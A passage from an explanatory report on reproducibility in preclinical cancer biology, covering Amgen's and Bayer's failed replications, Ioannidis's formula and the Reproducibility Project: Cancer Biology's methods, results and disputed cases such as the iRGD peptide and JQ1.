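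In the late 1990s Gorski's laboratory was one of several that had trouble reproducing Judah Folkman's work on compounds that stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Folkman gave reagents, protocols and advice to anyone who asked, and sent a member of his staff to help some laboratories. Part of the trouble in Gorski's laboratory was that the protein fragment it was using lost its shape easily. Without Folkman's help, the laboratory might have wrongly counted the finding as a failure.

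The biologist Mina Bissell later made this argument more generally, warning that many cell lines are so sensitive that a newcomer can alter the results without noticing. The blog post *Replication backlash* (2013) replied that researchers should then record as much as they can about the cells' surroundings. If a finding is so fragile that it takes a year to reproduce, the original paper should say so. A treatment that works only under one laboratory's conditions is unlikely to survive the variety among patients, so it hardly matters to a drug company whether the original effect was real. It matters more for judging the original scientists. Sensitive cells also don't easily explain why some laboratories failed to repeat their own results.

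Outside evidence supports Amgen's general finding but can't confirm its figure of six in 53. Bayer had found a similarly low success rate, but Begley and Ellis noted that some of the papers Bayer checked might be among Amgen's 53, so the two reports may not be fully independent. George Robertson, a university researcher, told Reuters that when he worked on brain diseases at Merck, he had also found many academic studies that did not hold up. Steckler cites a survey at MD Anderson, Ellis's own institution, in which about half of the respondents had at some point been unable to reproduce published data. That result is compatible with a fairly low failure rate, because a single failure in a career was enough to count. *Amgen Releases Secret Data on Three Failed Studies to Confirm Findings* (Keown, 2016) reports that Amgen did publish three failed replications in 2016.

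### Is a high failure rate normal for new findings?

Begley and Ellis called their result shocking, but Gorski thought they should have expected it. He argued that the most prestigious journals look for surprising results, which are the most tentative in science. Amgen had selected the newest claims from those and similar journals. Flier was shocked by the 11% confirmation rate but agrees that unexpected findings are more likely than routine ones to be false.

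The epidemiologist John Ioannidis had put this argument into a formula in 2005, in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Let R be the number of true hypotheses that a field tests for each false one. Let α be the significance threshold and 1−β the power, so that β is the chance of missing a real effect. Then the share of positive findings that are true is

(1−β)R / ((1−β)R + α).

The numerator is proportional to the number of true positives, and the α in the denominator is proportional to the number of false positives. The earlier example of 100 proteins, ten of which affected tumour growth, is the same calculation with R = 1/9 and 60% power.

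Suppose instead that only one hypothesis is true for every 20 that are false (R = 1/20), and that α is 0.05. Of 2,100 hypotheses tested, 100 will be true and 2,000 false. About 100 of the false ones will reach significance by chance. With 80% power, 80 of the true ones will also reach significance, so 44% of the positive findings will be true. With 20% power, only 20 of the true ones will, and the share falls to 17%.

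These figures assume that researchers report every result honestly. The last two rows of the table show what happens if they turn one in ten negative results into positive ones, for instance by trying several analyses and reporting the best.

| Power | Negative results turned positive | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | 80 | 100 | 44% |
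| 20% | None | 20 | 100 | 17% |
| 80% | 1 in 10 | 82 | 290 | 22% |
| 20% | 1 in 10 | 28 | 290 | 9% |

If Amgen's papers were a random sample from some larger group, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate in that group would run from about 5% to 23%. Any comparison with the table has to allow for replications that miss real effects. If Amgen's own experiments had 80% power, it should have confirmed about 20 of the 53 findings if 44% were true, and about eight if 17% were true. The second figure is close to the six it did confirm. So a result like Amgen's could arise without any misconduct or bias if the original hypotheses were unlikely to be true and the experiments were small.

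That doesn't show that they did, because nobody knows R for these 53 papers, and the share of positive findings that are true depends heavily on it. With one true hypothesis for every five false ones and 80% power, 76% of positive findings would be true, and Amgen's result would need some other explanation. Amgen also required findings to hold in extra models, which could have lowered its success rate whatever the share of true findings.

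Long odds also do not justify publishing a finding after one experiment. In the first row of the table, suppose researchers publish only if a second, independent experiment is also positive. The true positives fall from 80 to 64 and the false positives from 100 to five, so 93% of the published findings are true. This requires that the second experiment be fair and that researchers report it whatever it shows. The scientist who published one success in six did not meet the second condition. Gorski is right that new ideas often fail, but researchers can catch many of the failures before publication.

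Gorski also blamed the companies for chasing new papers too quickly and suggested that Begley could have waited for more evidence. Reuters reported that in the late 1990s most potential cancer targets had 100 to 200 publications behind them, but by 2012 a target might have fewer than six. But waiting helps only if later papers test the original claim, and Begley and Ellis had found whole fields in which later papers did not.

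Amgen picked unusually novel papers and judged them by a demanding standard, so the 11%, like Bayer's figure, is more useful as a warning to companies choosing among new and surprising papers than as an estimate of how much cancer research is false. Begley and Ellis did not explain who labelled the 53 papers as landmarks, or whether this happened before the results were in. If the label came afterwards, memorable disappointments may have been more likely to make the list. People often repeat the figure without these qualifications. *Publishing gold standard science*, a November 2025 editorial by McNally, Jackson and colleagues, states that only six of the 53 studies "could be reliably reproduced", without mentioning how Amgen chose the papers or defined success.

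A high failure rate among new findings may be acceptable if someone catches the failures. Flier cites a 2020 modelling study in which Lewandowsky and Oberauer concluded that science can work efficiently when researchers publish many uncertain findings and then replicate the ones that attract interest. Amgen tried to replicate the findings that interested it, but it kept the results private, so other companies could still spend money on the 47 papers whose findings it could not confirm, and academic researchers could keep building on them.

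## The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, 2013 to 2020: why most experiments could not be repeated

Nobody outside Bayer and Amgen could check the two companies' evidence. The organisers of the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran a similar test in public. They named the papers, published a plan for each replication before the experiments began and posted the data afterwards. They selected 193 experiments to repeat but completed only 50.

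### How the project worked

Elizabeth Iorns, a cancer biologist, had founded Science Exchange, a company that connects customers with laboratories that do experiments for a fee. *The Cancer Test* (Kaiser, 2015) reports that drug companies often used it to have published findings repeated before they spent money on them. Iorns wanted to test academic research in the same way. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation gave $1.3 million, about $26,000 per paper, and introduced Iorns to the Center for Open Science, a non-profit in Virginia that promotes transparency in research. Timothy Errington managed the project for the Center.

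To choose the papers, Errington and colleagues searched two databases for the 400 most cited cancer papers of each year from 2010 to 2012, as they described in their 2014 design paper. This gave 1,383 papers. They divided each paper's citation count by the highest in the set, did the same for a measure of readership and online attention, and ranked the papers by the sum. They worked down each year's ranking until they had 50, skipping clinical trials, reviews, sequencing studies and anything that needed samples or equipment they were unlikely to obtain. The team later replaced three papers that proved unfeasible, so the usual count is 53. Journals in the *Nature* and *Cell* families had published 46 of these.

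The team picked an average of 3.6 experiments from each paper rather than trying to repeat them all, favouring those that supported the main conclusions. From a paper by the biologist Richard Young with about 30 experiments, it chose four. Begley, formerly of Amgen, sat on the project's advisory board but left in 2014. He told Kaiser that some of the chosen papers had such serious flaws, including missing controls, that repeating them was a waste of time. His objection was reasonable, but other researchers were citing these papers heavily and had no public evidence on whether even the basic results would recur.

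Of the 48 laboratories that took part, 26 were contract research organisations, which are companies that do experiments for clients, and 22 were university facilities that do specialised work for other researchers. The organisers expected such laboratories to be less biased than academic rivals or friends of the original authors, though their staff knew what the papers had reported. Some of the original authors thought Iorns's company had a conflict of interest because it got the business. Iorns replied that the company was donating its fee of about 5% to the project.

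Many of those authors also doubted that hired laboratories could match a specialised team. Young said that graduate students often spend years perfecting a technique. Jeff Settleman, who had two papers on the list, compared the project to giving him and the chef Julia Child the same recipe. Iorns answered that the hired laboratories often had more experience with the technique than the original authors, and that two cooks should produce the same meal if the recipe is detailed enough. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* later found no consistent link between the type of laboratory and whether a replication succeeded. That doesn't settle the argument, because the comparison covered only kinds of hired laboratory, not the specialists Young had in mind.

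For each paper, the team wrote a Registered Report, a plan that the journal *eLife* reviewed and accepted before the experiment began. *eLife* promised to judge the finished study by whether the team had followed the plan, whatever the results. *What have we learned?*, an *eLife* editorial by Rodgers and Collings (2021), says that an original author helped review both the plan and the finished study where possible. The planned animal experiments used 30 animals on average, compared with 24 in the originals, to reach the project's minimum of 80% statistical power.

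### Where the experiments were lost

The table follows the experiments through the project, using figures from the 2021 account by Errington and colleagues.

| Stage | Experiments | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 193 | 53 |
| Kept after contact with the original authors | 110 | – |
| Submitted to *eLife* in a plan | 97 | 32 |
| Included in a published plan | 87 | 29 |
| Started | 76 | 29 |
| Completed | 50 | 23 |

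The team did not complete 143 experiments, 117 of which it never started. Most of the unfinished experiments therefore provide evidence about record-keeping, cooperation and money, but very little about whether the original findings were true.

The team made its biggest cut early, dropping 83 experiments after corresponding with the original authors. In some cases the authors would not share a necessary material, or the paperwork for sending it looked likely to take too long. Other experiments were viable, but the team wanted to save its money for work that was further along. Errington and colleagues do not say how many experiments were dropped for each reason. *eLife* also rejected two of the 32 plans, and the team withdrew a third because the revisions that reviewers wanted would have cost too much.

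### Missing details, data and materials

All 193 experiments needed some clarification from the original authors. Seventeen needed only a few details, but 99 needed at least a moderate amount of clarification. Papers left out catalogue numbers for reagents, the density of cells in a dish and the days when researchers took measurements.

Data were public for only four experiments. The original authors sent raw data for another 31 and summary statistics for 27, but for 131 experiments (68%) they shared nothing. The team needed at least an average and a measure of spread to calculate the effect size and work out how many mice or dishes of cells to use. It often estimated the average and spread from the heights of the bars in published graphs. Fifty-three experiments came with only representative images or graphs. When the team had nothing else, it treated the one example shown as the average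 and tried a range of guesses for the spread. If the true spread was larger than the guess, the replication would be too small.

Some authors helped a great deal. One group, which had studied how a protein in the tissue around a tumour affects the tumour's growth, shared its raw data, tumour cells, mouse stock numbers and a detailed protocol, along with a test it had left out of its paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures. The replication team rated the authors very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments. For 32%, the authors were no help or did not reply.

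The size of the request explains little of this difference. Authors who received longer lists of questions were only slightly less helpful on average (correlation −0.20). Kaiser interviewed about a quarter of the lead investigators, and many said the requests had meant 20, 30 or more emails and up to two weeks of full-time work for a graduate student. Young saw little point in this, because a European laboratory had already published a replication of his study. Iorns thought the amount of work showed how much the papers had left out.

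Even authors who agreed to share a material could not always deliver it. The team asked for key materials for 136 experiments, and the authors offered some for 94 of them. One offer was for a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used to carry genetic material into cells. The team needed it to repeat a study of PTENP1, a defective copy of the tumour-suppressing gene *PTEN*. The institutions first had to sign a material transfer agreement, a contract that sets the terms for sharing research materials. They still had not finalised it after more than a year, so the team built the plasmid itself, at extra cost, and deposited it with Addgene, a repository from which any laboratory can order it. The replication was published in 2020, and *Pseudogenes, RNAs and new reproducibility norms* (Calin, 2020) described it as a partial success.

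Delays like this made the project more expensive. The team had budgeted $25,000 per paper. Its average estimate rose to about $36,000 when *eLife* began reviewing the plans and $42,000 when data collection started, and the final average was $52,574. At that rate, all 53 papers would have cost about $2.8 million, more than twice the original grant, not counting project management. In December 2015, Grens reported in *Reproducibility Initiative Shrinks* that the organisers had cut their target from 50 papers to 37. By July 2018 they had cut it to 18, according to Kwon's *Effort to Reproduce Cancer Studies Scales Down to 18 Papers*. The papers that went through the whole process took almost four years on average, nearly half of it in the laboratory.

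### Experiments that did not work as planned

By the time an experiment began, the team had a full protocol that outside experts had reviewed, and often the original materials too. Even so, only 25 of the 87 planned experiments (29%) needed no further changes. Eleven never started, and the other 51 needed changes ranging from a different antibody concentration to a new source of tumour cells. The team made all the changes for 21 of these 51, some of them for 18 and none for 12. Large changes were no less likely to succeed than small ones.

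In one study, the replicators had to give mice a drug only after the tumour cells glowed brightly enough to show that the disease had reached a set stage. The mice became ill, but the replicators could not detect a glow. They then selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find the right timing and finished the experiment.

A similar attempt to repeat a study of glioblastoma, a brain cancer, failed. The original paper reported that some glioblastoma cells turn into the cells that line a tumour's blood vessels, and that killing these converted cells in mice shrinks the tumour. To kill only the converted cells, researchers give the tumour cells a gene that makes them vulnerable to a drug. They attach it to a DNA switch from *Tie2*, a gene active mainly in cells lining blood vessels. The plan required at least 80% of the cells to show a fluorescent marker for the added gene before the mouse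 experiment could begin. The replicators obtained new cells and plasmids and tried changes that the original authors suggested, but they never got every group of cells to 80%. They stopped because costs were rising and they could see no solution. No mouse had received the cells, so they did not test the claim about shrinking tumours.

They did complete one experiment from the same paper. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes this experiment, which checked a result from the original paper's supplementary material, that *Tie2* is much less active in glioblastoma cells than in cells from blood vessels. The replication found a difference in the same direction. The glioblastoma paper therefore counts as one of the 23 with a completed replication, even though nobody repeated the experiment behind its most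 striking claim.

One of Settleman's papers shows how the recipe problem can arise. It reported that about 0.3% of lung cancer cells of one type survived nine days of treatment with the drug erlotinib, and it investigated how. The replicators used the same dose for the same time, and about 6% of the cells survived. At ten times the dose, about 1% survived. Their cells or supply of the drug may have differed from the originals. They had to decide whether a faithful replication should use the same dose or aim for the same survival rate. They stopped before testing how the cells survived.

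### Objections before and after the results

Original authors had often told Amgen that it had done their experiments wrong, and outsiders could not tell whether the complaint was fair. The project's published plans made this easier to judge, because they recorded what reviewers had accepted before anyone knew the result.

For example, one study had found that cells from Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, were unusually sensitive to PARP inhibitors, drugs that interfere with DNA repair. The replicators could not get all of the original cell lines and proposed using other Ewing's sarcoma lines instead. The reviewers did not object to this, but they asked for other improvements, such as a check that all the cells were multiplying when they received the drug.

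Vanden Heuvel, Maddox and colleagues (2018) reported in *Replication Study* that the Ewing's cells were again more sensitive overall than cells from another bone cancer, but the difference was not statistically significant. The reviewers now suggested that the different cell lines might explain this. They also questioned the timing of one experiment, although it matched the original. They wanted the replicators to call the result "inconclusive". The replicators discussed the possible explanations in their paper but refused to use the label.

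Testing the original and substitute cell lines side by side could show whether the reviewers were right, and they may have been. But they had accepted the substitutes as a fair test before seeing the result, and they would presumably have accepted a success in those lines as support for the finding. An objection raised only after a disappointing result is a reason to do another experiment, but the result should still count until someone does that experiment.

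*eLife* mostly kept its promise to ignore the results when deciding what to publish. It accepted 17 of the 18 completed studies that the team submitted, and the team posted the other as a preprint. So failed replications stayed on the record, unlike those at the drug companies, and any bias in the final sample must come mainly from earlier stages.

### What the missing experiments do to the sample

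The team completed 50 of the 193 experiments, including those whose results contradicted the original. Some news reports treated the unfinished experiments as failures. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Problems in cancer studies* stated that only 50 experiments "were reproducible", and Science News' *A massive 8-year effort finds that much cancer research can’t be replicated* made the same mistake.

The reason an experiment went unfinished determines how much it should lower confidence in the original claim. An unsigned contract or an exhausted budget is no evidence against the claim. The glioblastoma case is harder to interpret. If cells do not behave as a paper described, even after the original authors have given advice, the paper may have been wrong about them, or the replicators may have missed a step that nobody knew was important. Such a failure is a reason for some doubt, but it is much weaker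 evidence than a completed experiment that finds no effect.

The completed experiments may not be typical of the 193. They were probably easier on average, since the team could get the materials and make the methods work. They may also have been sounder. Authors who kept good records and answered questions may have been more careful, and an experiment that depended on a mistake about how the cells behave would have tended to break down before it produced a result. If so, the completed experiments would make the field look more reliable than it is. But difficult experiments can also be correct, and losing many of those would make the field look less reliable than it is. The team also dropped viable experiments because they were at an early stage, which probably had little to do with whether the findings were true.

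The only direct evidence comes from the experiments that the team finished. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* found that these replications were not consistently more successful when the original authors had shared materials or given better clarifications. This is some reason to doubt that cooperative authors had sounder findings, but it can't rule that out, because the least cooperative authors' experiments were less likely to be finished. The team said it did not know whether the obstacles had made successful replication more or less likely.

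The missing experiments could have changed the overall replication rate a lot. Slightly under half of the effects in the completed experiments replicated by the project's main summary measure. For simplicity, suppose that 25 of the 50 completed experiments held up. The rate for all 193 experiments would then be 13% if none of the missing 143 held up and 87% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall rate would still be 35% if 30% of the missing experiments held up, and 65% if 70% did.

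## What the cancer biology replications found, and how the results were disputed

The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments it had selected, and these tested 158 separate effects. One experiment can test several effects, such as by measuring both the size of a mouse's tumour and how long the mouse lives. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, the team's final analysis, compares each effect with the original. The original authors had interpreted 136 of the effects as positive, meaning that a treatment or a gene made a difference, and 22 as null. For 41 effects, the original papers showed only a representative image without numbers, so some of the comparisons leave these out.

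### Smaller effects, mostly in the same direction

Of the 136 positive effects, 108 (79%) went in the same direction in the replication. If all the effects had been noise, about half would have done so by chance. Assuming that real effects always keep their direction, 79% agreement would mean that very roughly 59% of the effects were real in some form. The true share may be lower, because some measurements can go in only one direction and so agree whenever the replicators detect anything.

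Effect sizes held up much less well. For the 97 positive effects with usable numbers, the median effect size fell from 2.96 standard deviations in the original experiments to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. In the earlier example, untreated tumours averaged 1,000 cubic millimetres with a standard deviation of 300. An effect of 2.96 would shrink the average tumour to about 110 cubic millimetres, and an effect of 0.43 to about 870. The replication found a smaller effect in 94 of the 97 cases. If the published sizes had been accurate on average, this would have happened about half the time.

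Small experiments and a preference for significant results could produce much of this drop. The median sample size behind an original positive effect was eight, and a difference between two groups of four is significant only if it exceeds about 1.7 standard deviations. But the published effect sizes were not all noise, since larger original effects tended to be larger in replication too, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

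In 42 of the 97 cases (43%), the replication was statistically significant in the original direction. The team calculated that about 87% should have been if the originals and replications were measuring the same effects. Chance should therefore have produced about 13 failures, but there were 55. Of those, 48 were not significant and seven were significant in the opposite direction. If none of the effects existed, chance would produce two or three such reversals. The excess suggests that the cells, animals or procedures sometimes differed between laboratories, but the evidence is weak because effects from the same experiment tend to fail together.

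### Five ways to define a successful replication

In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) asked what should count as the "same" result when researchers repeat a study. The team never settled on one answer and used five yes-or-no criteria for its main summary. These criteria can give conflicting results for the same pair of experiments.

Suppose an original experiment found an effect of 2.0 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4), and the replication found 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3).

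- **Direction and significance.** The replication's effect is positive and its interval excludes zero, so it passes.
- **Original effect inside the replication's interval.** The original 2.0 lies outside the range from 0.1 to 1.3, so the replication fails.
- **Replication effect inside the original's interval.** The new 0.7 lies just inside the range from 0.6 to 3.4, so it passes.
- **Replication effect inside the prediction interval.** This interval shows where a new experiment's result should fall 95% of the time if both experiments measure the same effect. It allows for chance variation in both of them. The confidence intervals extend 1.4 and 0.6 on either side of their estimates, so the prediction interval extends √(1.4² + 0.6²) = 1.52 on either side of 2.0, from 0.48 to 3.52. The replication passes.
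- **Combined evidence.** A meta-analysis averages the two results and gives more weight to the more precise one. The weights are 1/1.4² = 0.51 for the original and 1/0.6² = 2.78 for the replication. The average is 0.90, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.45. This excludes zero, so the replication passes.

The replication passes four of the five criteria and would count as a success, even though its effect is 65% smaller than the original. A company that needed an effect of at least 1.5 to justify a drug programme would call the same result a failure.

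Greater precision can make a replication look worse. Suppose the original found an effect of 2.0 with an interval from 1.9 to 2.1, and the replication found 1.8 with an interval from 1.7 to 1.9. The second effect is only 10% smaller, but the replication fails all three criteria that compare an effect with an interval, so it passes only two of the five and counts as a failure.

The table gives the project's results for the 112 effects that the team could judge by all five criteria. For null effects, a replication passes the significance and combined-evidence criteria if the result is not significant.

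| Criterion | Positive effects (97) | Null effects (15) | Together (112) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction and significance | 43% | 73% | 47% |
| Original effect inside replication's interval | 18% | 73% | 25% |
| Replication effect inside original's interval | 43% | 80% | 48% |
| Replication effect inside prediction interval | 58% | 80% | 61% |
| Combined evidence | 62% | 67% | 63% |
| At least three of the five | 40% | 80% | 46% |

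In the peer review published with *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, a reviewer asked whether the prediction interval was the most relevant test, since it accounts for the original result's uncertainty. The team answered that methodologists disagree about the best measure, and that very precise experiments can fail this test over trivial differences. The test can also make an imprecise original experiment harder to contradict. If the original interval in the example had run from 0.05 to 3.95, a replication that found exactly zero would have passed, because the prediction interval would have included zero.

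The combined-evidence criterion is also lenient, because any exaggeration in the original result carries over into the average of the original and the replication. The team published all its replication results but could not know how many unsuccessful experiments the original laboratories had left out.

Null effects passed twice as often as positive ones, though there were only 15 null effects. A small experiment often misses a modest effect, and a second one will often miss it too, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that the original researchers had established the null effects more carefully. When the team combined the original and replication data, five of the 15 became significant. Missed effects are most worrying in safety tests, because a toxic treatment can look harmless if the few animals tested stay healthy.

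### Why animal experiments did worse

In the replications, only three of the 25 positive effects from animal experiments (12%) were significant in the original direction, compared with 39 of the 72 (54%) from other experiments, such as those on cells in dishes. This gap is worrying for drug companies because they use animal results to decide which treatments to test in people.

The team's explanation is that the animal effects were smaller to begin with. The median original effect was 1.61 in animals and 3.65 elsewhere. In the replications, these medians fell by similar proportions, 84% and 78%, to 0.25 and 0.79. Detecting an effect of 0.79 with 80% power requires about 25 samples per group. Detecting an effect of 0.25 requires about 250 animals per group, but the median sample size in the animal replications was 15.

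The direction of the results fits this explanation. Replications matched the original direction for 63% of animal effects, compared with 85% of other effects. If the true effect were 0.25, a comparison of two groups of seven would show the correct direction a little under 70% of the time. But a few sizeable effects and many nonexistent ones could produce similar figures, so we can't tell from the data whether most of the animal findings were exaggerated or false.

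In the team's analysis, the size of the original effect was the clearest predictor of success. Shared materials, good clarifications from the original authors and the type of laboratory did not consistently predict it. The analysis could have missed a moderate influence from these factors, because the 97 positive effects came from only 33 experiments and some of the factors were strongly correlated with each other.

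The project could not test Begley's advice about blinding because none of the 15 original animal experiments reported it, which left no blinded group for comparison. One reported assigning animals to groups at random, and none reported calculating its sample size in advance. All 15 replications calculated their sample sizes and 13 reported randomisation, but only five reported blinding.

### The tumour-penetrating peptide

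The individual cases differ more than the summary figures show. One of the most disputed replications concerned iRGD, a peptide (a short chain of amino acids) that is supposed to help cancer drugs get into tumours. Sugahara and colleagues (2010), in *Coadministration of a Tumor-Penetrating Peptide Enhances the Efficacy of Cancer Drugs*, reported that iRGD made tumour tissue in mice more permeable, so that a drug injected at the same time could reach cells far from the blood vessels without being chemically attached to the peptide. If this held in patients, doctors could make existing cancer drugs more effective by adding one injection.

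In the project's *Replication Study* of this paper, Mantis and colleagues (2017) gave the peptide and the chemotherapy drug doxorubicin to mice with human prostate tumours. The table compares their results with the original ones, some of which they had to estimate from graphs.

| Measurement | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Doxorubicin in tumours with the peptide, relative to doxorubicin alone | 7.15 times | 0.86 times |
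| Tumour weight, untreated | 1.2 g | 1.20 g |
| Tumour weight, doxorubicin alone | 0.82 g | 0.72 g |
| Tumour weight, doxorubicin and peptide | 0.35 g | 0.67 g |
| Dying tumour cells with doxorubicin and peptide, relative to untreated | 2.6 times | 0.71 times |

The tumours grew to about the expected size and doxorubicin alone had about the expected effect on tumour weight, so the basic mouse model seems to have worked. Only the peptide's contribution was missing. The one result that matched was that the treatment, at this dose, did not change the animals' body weight.

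Erkki Ruoslahti, the senior scientist behind the original work, objected. Bio-IT World's *Reproducibility Project Dismisses Landmark Cancer Studies Without Investigation* (2017) quotes him asking *Nature*, "Have three generations of postdocs in my lab fooled themselves"? According to PharmTech, he said that at least a dozen other laboratories had replicated the finding. He told Science News that the replicators "didn’t do any troubleshooting" and that their design seemed "set up to make us look maximally bad". Errington replied that the team had published the design in advance, and that what Ruoslahti called troubleshooting was fishing for a particular result.

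Both descriptions can be fair, depending on what the researchers adjust and when they stop. If they change the method until the peptide appears to work, they will eventually get a false positive. If they first check that a new batch of peptide is active, using a test agreed on before they treat any mice, they can fix a faulty reagent without favouring either outcome. Mantis and colleagues listed possible explanations for their result, including differences in how laboratories make the peptide, gradual changes in the cell line, the temperature of the mouse rooms and the animals' gut bacteria, but they had not tested any of them.

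Mantis and colleagues cite another laboratory that used the same strain of mouse, with liver tumours, and found that the peptide helped doxorubicin enter the tumours and shrink them. A second reported a benefit with a different drug in lung tumours. A third found that the peptide helped doxorubicin enter prostate cancer cells in a dish, but only when the two were chemically joined, which goes against the most useful part of the original claim. Laboratories that saw no benefit may have been less likely to publish. These studies make it more likely that the peptide sometimes works, but they don't explain why the effect disappeared when the project repeated the original experiment.

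Small groups could explain some of the replication's results better than others. The tumour weights came from seven mice per group, and an experiment of that size would detect an effect half as large as the published one less than 30% of the time. The amount of doxorubicin in the tumours was measured in only four mice per group, but the original effect was 7.41 standard deviations and the upper limit of the replication's confidence interval was 1.11. That result is hard to reconcile with an effect anywhere near the published one, although the original confidence interval was wide enough to reach down to 0.89.

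The peptide, now called certepetide, has since reached Phase II trials. In January 2025, OncLive (2025) reported the first results from ASCEND, a trial in patients with advanced pancreatic cancer. Adding the peptide to chemotherapy did not improve progression-free survival, the time before the cancer grows or the patient dies. Six months into treatment, 49.0% of the patients who received the peptide and 40.8% of the others were alive without progression.

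*Certepetide Plus Chemotherapy Shows ORR, PFS Benefits Over Placebo in Metastatic PDAC* (Doherty, 2025) described more encouraging results from another 63 patients, who were in a part of the trial that gave two doses of the peptide each treatment day. Median progression-free survival was 7.5 months with the peptide and 4.7 months with a placebo (p = 0.08). Tumours responded in 45.2% of patients given the peptide and 19% of those given the placebo. Overall survival was 10.3 months with the peptide and 9.2 with the placebo, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.64). Only 25% of the 21 placebo patients were free of progression at six months, well below the 40.8% in the January results. As in the lithium study in ALS mice, a control group that did unusually badly may account for some of the apparent benefit.

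Fierce Biotech's *Cancer imaging company buys Lisata for phase 2-stage solid tumor drug* lists Phase II studies of the peptide in three types of cancer. The sale it reported had fallen through by August 2026, according to 1stOncology's *Lisata Therapeutics Provides Update Following Termination of Merger Agreement* (2026). The trials can't settle the dispute about the mice, because they involve a different cancer and different chemotherapy. If the drug helped patients, that would show the general idea was right even if the prostate tumour experiment was wrong.

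### A finding that mostly held up, and one that missed significance

The project had more success with a 2011 paper by Delmore and colleagues on multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. They tested JQ1, a compound that blocks BET bromodomains, which are parts of certain proteins that help switch genes on. They reported that JQ1 suppressed *MYC*, a gene that drives many cancers, and that it reduced tumours and lengthened survival in mice.

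Aird and colleagues (2017) repeated the main experiments and found that eight hours of treatment cut *MYC* activity in myeloma cells to about 13% of its starting level, compared with about 9% in the original study. Treated mice also lived longer than untreated mice. More than half were still alive when the study ended on day 36, while median survival without the drug was 24.5 days.

The effect on tumours was harder to measure. The cancer cells carried a gene that made them glow, so a mouse's brightness showed roughly how much cancer it had. On day 22 the treated mice were 64% dimmer on average than the untreated ones, close to the 70% in the original, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.205). By then five of the 12 untreated mice had died, compared with one of the 12 treated mice. If the dead mice had the most cancer, their absence would have made the untreated group look healthier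 than it was, so the drug's effect on survival would have made its effect on tumours harder to detect. The result counts as a failure by the significance criterion, but it is little evidence against the original claim.

The replicators also added a control that the original study had lacked, a mirror-image version of JQ1 that cannot block BET bromodomains. As expected, it barely affected *MYC* in cells, but in mice neither survival nor tumour brightness differed significantly between the two versions. The survival benefit of JQ1 appeared again, but the added control raises some doubt about whether JQ1 kept the mice alive by blocking BET bromodomains. With 12 mice per group, the result does not show that the inactive version works.

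By 2016 several companies were testing BET inhibitors in patients. Aird and colleagues cite an early report in which two of four people with NUT midline carcinoma, a rare cancer, benefited from one of these drugs and a third person's disease stopped advancing. Low platelet counts were a common side effect in another trial. In *Small molecules remain on target for c-Myc*, Sun and Gao (2017) noted that some human cancers resist JQ1 but saw opportunities for more specific drugs. Gao had reviewed both the plan for the replication and the finished study.

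A third dispute was about statistics. Atul Butte, a computational biologist, and his colleagues had written a program to find new uses for existing drugs. It predicted that cimetidine, an ulcer drug, would work against a type of lung cancer, and the drug did shrink lung tumours in mice. Kandela, Aird and Iorns (2017) repeated the mouse experiment and again found smaller tumours in the treated animals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

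The result depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. Making several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive, so researchers apply a stricter threshold to each. Science News reported that the replication team got very similar results to the original but could not rule out chance after the correction. "If they want a headline that says ‘It didn’t replicate,’ they just created one," Butte said. Errington answered that the correction was necessary, and that the effect was significant when the team combined the two studies.

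Errington was right to insist on a correction, but Butte was also right that the label "not significant" would mislead many readers. The survival result for JQ1 was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.024 against a corrected threshold of 0.025. One more early death among the treated mice might have turned that success into a failure.

News reports simplified the results. PharmTech counted two of the first five replications as confirming the original finding, one as not confirming it, and two as impossible to interpret because the tumours had grown too fast or too slowly to show whether the treatment worked. Bio-IT World cites a headline suggesting all five studies might be "Complete Bogus".

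### General objections and the project's replies

Original authors had doubted from the start that hired laboratories could match their skills. In reply, *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* cites a case from psychology, where critics had blamed an earlier project's failures on poor replications. Other researchers repeated some of those studies with improved protocols that experts and original authors had reviewed in advance, and the findings did not replicate any better. This evidence is less useful for cancer biology than for psychology, because a cancer experiment may depend on skill at placing tumour cells in a mouse's prostate. The iRGD experiment had a partial check on the replicators' skill, since the untreated tumours and those treated with doxorubicin alone grew much as they had in the original. The objection is harder to answer for replications without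 such a check.

The project usually repeated each experiment only once, which the team acknowledged could not settle any individual case. It wrote that it had reached a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings. It chose to learn a little about many findings instead of a lot about a few. Bad luck or bad technique could explain a single failure, but there were 55 failures where about 13 were expected, and that excess needs a more general explanation.

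The sample sizes are a more serious problem. For positive effects, the replications had a median sample of 12, compared with eight in the originals, but the team had planned them around published effect sizes that were probably exaggerated. Some of the 55 failures therefore probably involved effects that were real but weaker than published. This explanation doesn't vindicate the original papers, because it assumes that they overstated their results. The drop in the median effect size also doesn't depend on whether any particular replication reached significance.

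Other critics pointed to differences in cell lines, animals or reagents, as the reviewers of the Ewing's sarcoma study had. The team welcomed such suggestions as ideas to test, but warned that people easily mistake them for evidence. It also accepted that it might have treated some important difference as irrelevant in its peer-reviewed plans.

Tudor Oprea, who reviewed the final analysis for *eLife*, argued that journals should retract papers whose results failed to replicate, or at least publish expressions of concern. The team disagreed, because one failed replication is rarely conclusive and the original finding might still appear under other conditions. Retracting every paper that failed once would also encourage readers to treat every other paper as proven. The team wanted journals to publish replications and let the evidence accumulate. The team seems right about retraction, since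 Butte would have lost a paper over a p-value. But someone who reads only the original paper may never learn that a replication exists.

### Why 11%, 25% and 46% cannot be ranked

Amgen's 11%, Bayer's 25% and the project's 46% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the companies were too pessimistic or that the project was too lenient.

| | Amgen | Bayer | Reproducibility Project |
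|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 11% | 25% | 46% |
| Unit | 53 papers | 57 projects, leaving out ten mixed cases | 112 effects |
| Basis for selection | Novelty and use to Amgen | Use to Bayer | Citations and readership |
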